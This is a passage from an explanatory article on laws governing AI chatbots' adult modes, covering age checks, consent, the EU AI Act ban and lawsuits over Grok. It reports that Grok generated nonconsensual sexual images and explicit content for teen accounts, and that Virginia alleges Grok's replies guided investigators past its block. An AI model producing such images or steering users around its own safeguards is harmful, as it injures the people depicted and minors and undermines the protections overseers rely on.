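To obtain real consent, the provider would have to ask the person depicted. OpenAI tried a version of this for non-sexual videos in its Sora app, which it has since closed. People could record their own face and voice, decide who could use them, and withdraw permission later. A similar system for sexual images would have to ask about sexual use separately, since agreeing to appear in a friend's joke video doesn't mean agreeing to appear in pornography. It would also need to check that the person giving permission was an adult, was the person in the picture and was not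 being pressured. Most providers would find it simpler to block sexual images of real people, even for users who have opted in.

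## What does the law require of these gates?

Since 2 December 2026, companies offering AI image tools in the European Union have had to prevent sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them, whatever setting the user has switched on. Most of the other law on mature modes concerns age. Britain, Australia and many American states no longer accept a stated birth year as proof of age where their rules on adult material apply. But legislators wrote these rules mostly with picture and video sites in mind, and they are often a poor fit for chatbots that write erotica. There are few legal requirements for warnings, and almost none for making sure adults understand them.

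### Britain's "highly effective" standard

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from it. Under Ofcom's guidance, a method must be accurate when tested, robust (works in real conditions and resists simple tricks), reliable (gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence) and fair (doesn't work much worse for some groups). Ofcom sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, so a company can't look up how many 17-year-olds its face check may let through.

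In its guidance, Ofcom accepts photo ID matched to a selfie, facial age estimation, credit cards, digital identity services, and checks through a bank, a mobile network or an email address. It rejects self-declaration, debit cards (which children can hold) and terms that merely ban under-18s. Services must also hide pornography until the user has passed the check. Grok's "18 or over" button would fail, and so would any warning screen on its own.

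According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A standalone image generator that makes pornography therefore needs an age check even if nobody can share the results. By January 2026, Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site over its age checks, and that month it opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind the companion service Joi.com.

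The Act's definitions of pornographic content for these duties exclude material that consists only of words. OpenAI's planned mode, which would have written erotica but excluded explicit images, audio and video, might therefore not have needed a highly effective age check in Britain. Our novelist could get her love scenes without proving her age, which seems reasonable. But under the same exception, a fifteen-year-old could have a sexual relationship with a text-only companion, and OpenAI's advisers were worried about that sort of conversation.

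The Act's second gap concerns illegal material. Ofcom could investigate Grok on X, where users share posts, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Ziady (2026), in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*, reported that the government promised in February 2026 to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers by amending a crime bill, which has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. However, according to Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, the government's amendments would let ministers rewrite parts of the Online Safety Act later, with Parliament limited to a yes-or-no vote. If the final text kept that approach, chatbot companies will have to wait for further regulations to learn their exact duties.

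### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia's rules deal with AI companions directly. In September 2025, eSafety registered codes drafted by industry bodies, which it can enforce with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The code covering AI companions has applied since 9 March 2026. It requires companies to assess how likely their chatbots are to produce sexual or other age-restricted material. Those with risky chatbots must either prevent such material or check that the user is an adult.

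The codes cover conversations as well as pictures, so a text-only mode has no exemption like the one in Britain. Acceptable checks include photo ID, facial age estimation and credit cards, but a user's own statement of age isn't enough by itself.

### What American states may require

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law on pornography sites. The law, H.B. 1181, applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify age with digital or government ID, or with a commercially reasonable method that relies on transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records. It isn't obvious that a face estimate, which Ofcom accepts, would count.

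The justices mainly disagreed about how strictly a court should review such a law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check, so the law burdens them only incidentally.

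Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, answered that the law singles out speech by its content and makes adults identify themselves to get speech they are entitled to. She thought showing a card to a shop assistant was quite different from sending identification to a pornography site, where the user can't know who will get it. She thought Texas should have to satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that no less restrictive measure would work, but she left open whether it could.

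The choice of test matters for a mature mode because Kagan's would require a court to compare ID checks with alternatives, such as filters on a child's device, and count the adults who refuse the checks. Texas could win under the majority's test without showing that its method was the best available. The evidence on adults who abandon age checks suggests that the burden is more than a formality, but it doesn't settle how much burden the Constitution allows.

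The ruling permits states to require age checks on sites like Pornhub. It doesn't establish that existing state laws cover AI assistants, and two parts of the Texas law make that doubtful.

The first is the definition of the material, which refers to "descriptions of actual, simulated, or animated displays or depictions" of sexual acts and body parts. A court could read "descriptions" to include prose, or decide that the whole phrase covers only pictures. The Constitution wouldn't rule out including prose, because the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene.

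The second is the one-third threshold, which is easy to apply to a site with a fixed stock of videos. An assistant makes its material on request, so it's unclear what a court would measure a third of. ChatGPT would probably fall well below the threshold however it's measured. Grok might not, if former employees were right that NSFW activity made up "well over half" of its traffic, but traffic isn't the same as published material. Kansas sets its threshold at a quarter, which would cover more services but leave the same uncertainty about what to measure. No court appears to have decided how these laws apply to generated text.

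### Notices, defaults and age signals

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include general assistants as well as dedicated companion apps. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must also state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

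The stricter duties apply only to users the operator *knows* are minors. As the governor signed it, the law requires operators to:

- tell these users that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them by default, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

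The last duty doesn't mention explicit prose, so erotic roleplay with a 14-year-old might comply as long as the chatbot produced no pictures and never told her to do anything. Grok's supposedly child-friendly companion produced explicit sexual content for accounts with teenage ages. xAI knew the stated ages, but the law might still not have covered the text.

SB 243 also doesn't require operators to find out anyone's age. An operator that never asks will know of fewer minors and so have fewer duties. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but they would have to show that the operator knew the user was a minor.

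A second California law, AB 1043, makes it harder for developers to claim they didn't know a user's age. As signed, it applies from 1 January 2027. Companies that make operating systems must ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age or birth date, then send apps a signal placing the user in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. App developers must request the signal, and once they have it, the law treats them as knowing the user's age band. If the signal shows that a user is 13 to 15, for example, the developer would then owe that user the duties in SB 243.

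The law relies on self-declaration, since nobody has to verify the age entered at set-up. Still, set-up is a better time to ask than the moment Grok's pop-up appeared. A parent setting up a ten-year-old's tablet has no reason to lie, and the child can't easily change the answer later when an app checks their age for "spicy" videos. A teenager who sets up his own phone can still give a false year, and every app would then receive it.

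In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in Congress. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for every chatbot account, and asking for a birth date would not be enough. This would affect many adults who only want help with tasks such as spreadsheets. In late November 2026, Virginia's attorney general still described an "absence of federal action" on AI in an interview reported in CNA's *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok AI's creation of child sexual* (2026).

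None of these laws requires a provider to tell adults what its mature mode will write, who can read their chats or whether the provider may withdraw the mode. General consumer law can penalize false statements on these points, but vague statements carry much less legal risk.

### Content that no switch may unlock

The EU ban, part of the AI Act, covers systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing identifiable people naked or in sexual acts without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider can't put such a system on the market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing this content, according to Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026). The ban also applies to people who use a system to produce such content.

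A general image generator such as Grok Imagine therefore isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it. Its legality depends on how well its safeguards work, and a promise in the terms of service wouldn't be a technical safeguard. The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on guidelines about how the ban applies. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers only images, video and sound, so it doesn't apply to an explicit written story about a real neighbour.

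Enforcement has started badly. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a think tank's count reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed regulators to apply the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, calls the prohibitions rushed and points out that companies in the EU can still export systems that are banned there.

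The American Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, the same deadline xAI promises. The Act does not cover fakes that someone generates but never shares. Its definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January would probably fall outside it.

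Britain goes further in punishing the person who makes the request. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), it has been a criminal offence since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one to be created. A user can commit the offence by typing the instruction, even if he never shares the image.

### What regulators got from xAI

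On 16 January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter, which is not a court order, demanding that it stop creating sexual images of minors and of people without their consent, and stop helping others create them. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the state's laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices, and gives the company five days to confirm what it was doing. xAI had announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothing two days before the letter. California had not sued by late November.

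A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general also wrote to xAI. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, they wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images and to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. X added a limited toggle for such edits in March.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. It asked whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented and removed illegal images, and used highly effective age checks for pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026).

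By October Ofcom had neither fined X nor reached a provisional finding. After Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes still see pornography, X fixed the problem. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case, though it continues to monitor the checks. The rest of the investigation, on illegal content and users' reports, was still undecided.

After talks with Ofcom, xAI also restricted the standalone Grok service. It stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools, and stopped companions such as Ani from having sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain. xAI withdrew these functions from British adults instead of asking them to prove their age. This protects children without collecting identity documents, but it leaves adults with no mode to choose, and a block based on internet addresses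 is easy to avoid with a VPN.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before deploying it. A Commission spokesman said that limiting some functions to subscribers changed nothing, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The Commission could find X in breach or accept commitments from it. X's earlier €120 million fine was for other failings, such as those in advertising transparency.

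On 3 December the investigation still had no outcome. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, in which it treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access. If she is right, X's approach would have missed the main harm even with a perfect age check, because the people in the altered photos never had to pass one. She asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had barely enforced the Digital Services Act. The Act regulates the platform, while the ban regulates the image tool itself, including outside X.

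### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon announced separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026, the first by American states over Grok's sexual images. Both suits use consumer protection law and allege that the companies behind Grok and X promoted them as safe while leaving out obvious safeguards and marketing "spicy mode". In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the companies knowingly designed the product that way.

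Virginia's case relies heavily on the companies' written promises of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The state alleges that nearly 30% of the images of children flagged in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study were still public a week or more later. It also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material in late 2025, and that police initially couldn't use over 90% of them because the reports lacked basic user and location data.

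A deception case can punish a company for promising safety and failing to provide it, but a company that promised less would be harder to sue on this theory. The states' allegations about missing safeguards therefore matter, because they don't depend entirely on what a user read.

Virginia is seeking a court order to stop the practices, repayment to consumers, the companies' profits from the practices, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. It is also seeking up to $1,000 per violation to cover the cost of investigating, according to FOX 5 DC. The total would depend on what the court counts as one violation, and Virginia cites about 6.4 million X accounts in the state in its complaint. Oregon is seeking damages, penalties and a court order. Before suing, Virginia gave the companies the chance to sign a formal undertaking to comply with the law, but they declined.

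The company responds that people who made such images deliberately broke its terms and worked around its protections. It also says it automatically screens every prompt and finished image, according to Gantert (2026) in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*. If Virginia can prove that Grok's responses guided the state's investigators past a block, the company will find it hard to put all the blame on users.

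More than a dozen individuals have sued as well. According to Gantert, xAI went to court in July to block a Minnesota law on AI tools that undress people, under which a company can owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful use or download. That case may affect image generators more than the consumer suits do, because the Minnesota law penalises a company for offering the function, regardless of what the company promised.

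### Would a birth-year box be enough?

| Jurisdiction and rule | What it requires | Would a birth-year box satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Online Safety Act: pornographic images, video or audio | Highly effective age assurance | No |
| UK, Online Safety Act: text only | No age check under the pornography duties | None needed under those duties |
| Australia, 2026 codes | Prevent sexual material on higher-risk companions, or check that the user is an adult | No |
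| Texas, H.B. 1181 | ID or transactional data, if more than a third of the site is sexual material harmful to minors | No, but the law may not cover an assistant |
| California, SB 243 | Notices for all users, and extra protections for known minors | No age check required; an honest answer under 18 triggers the protections |
| California, AB 1043, from January 2027 | Ask for an age at device set-up and pass an age band to apps | Yes at set-up, but an app must also request the signal |
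| US, GUARD Act, as introduced | Verify age and bar minors from AI companions | No |
| EU, AI Act ban | Safeguards against nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Irrelevant, since no user's age makes it lawful |
| US, Take It Down Act | No publication of nonconsensual intimate images, and removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
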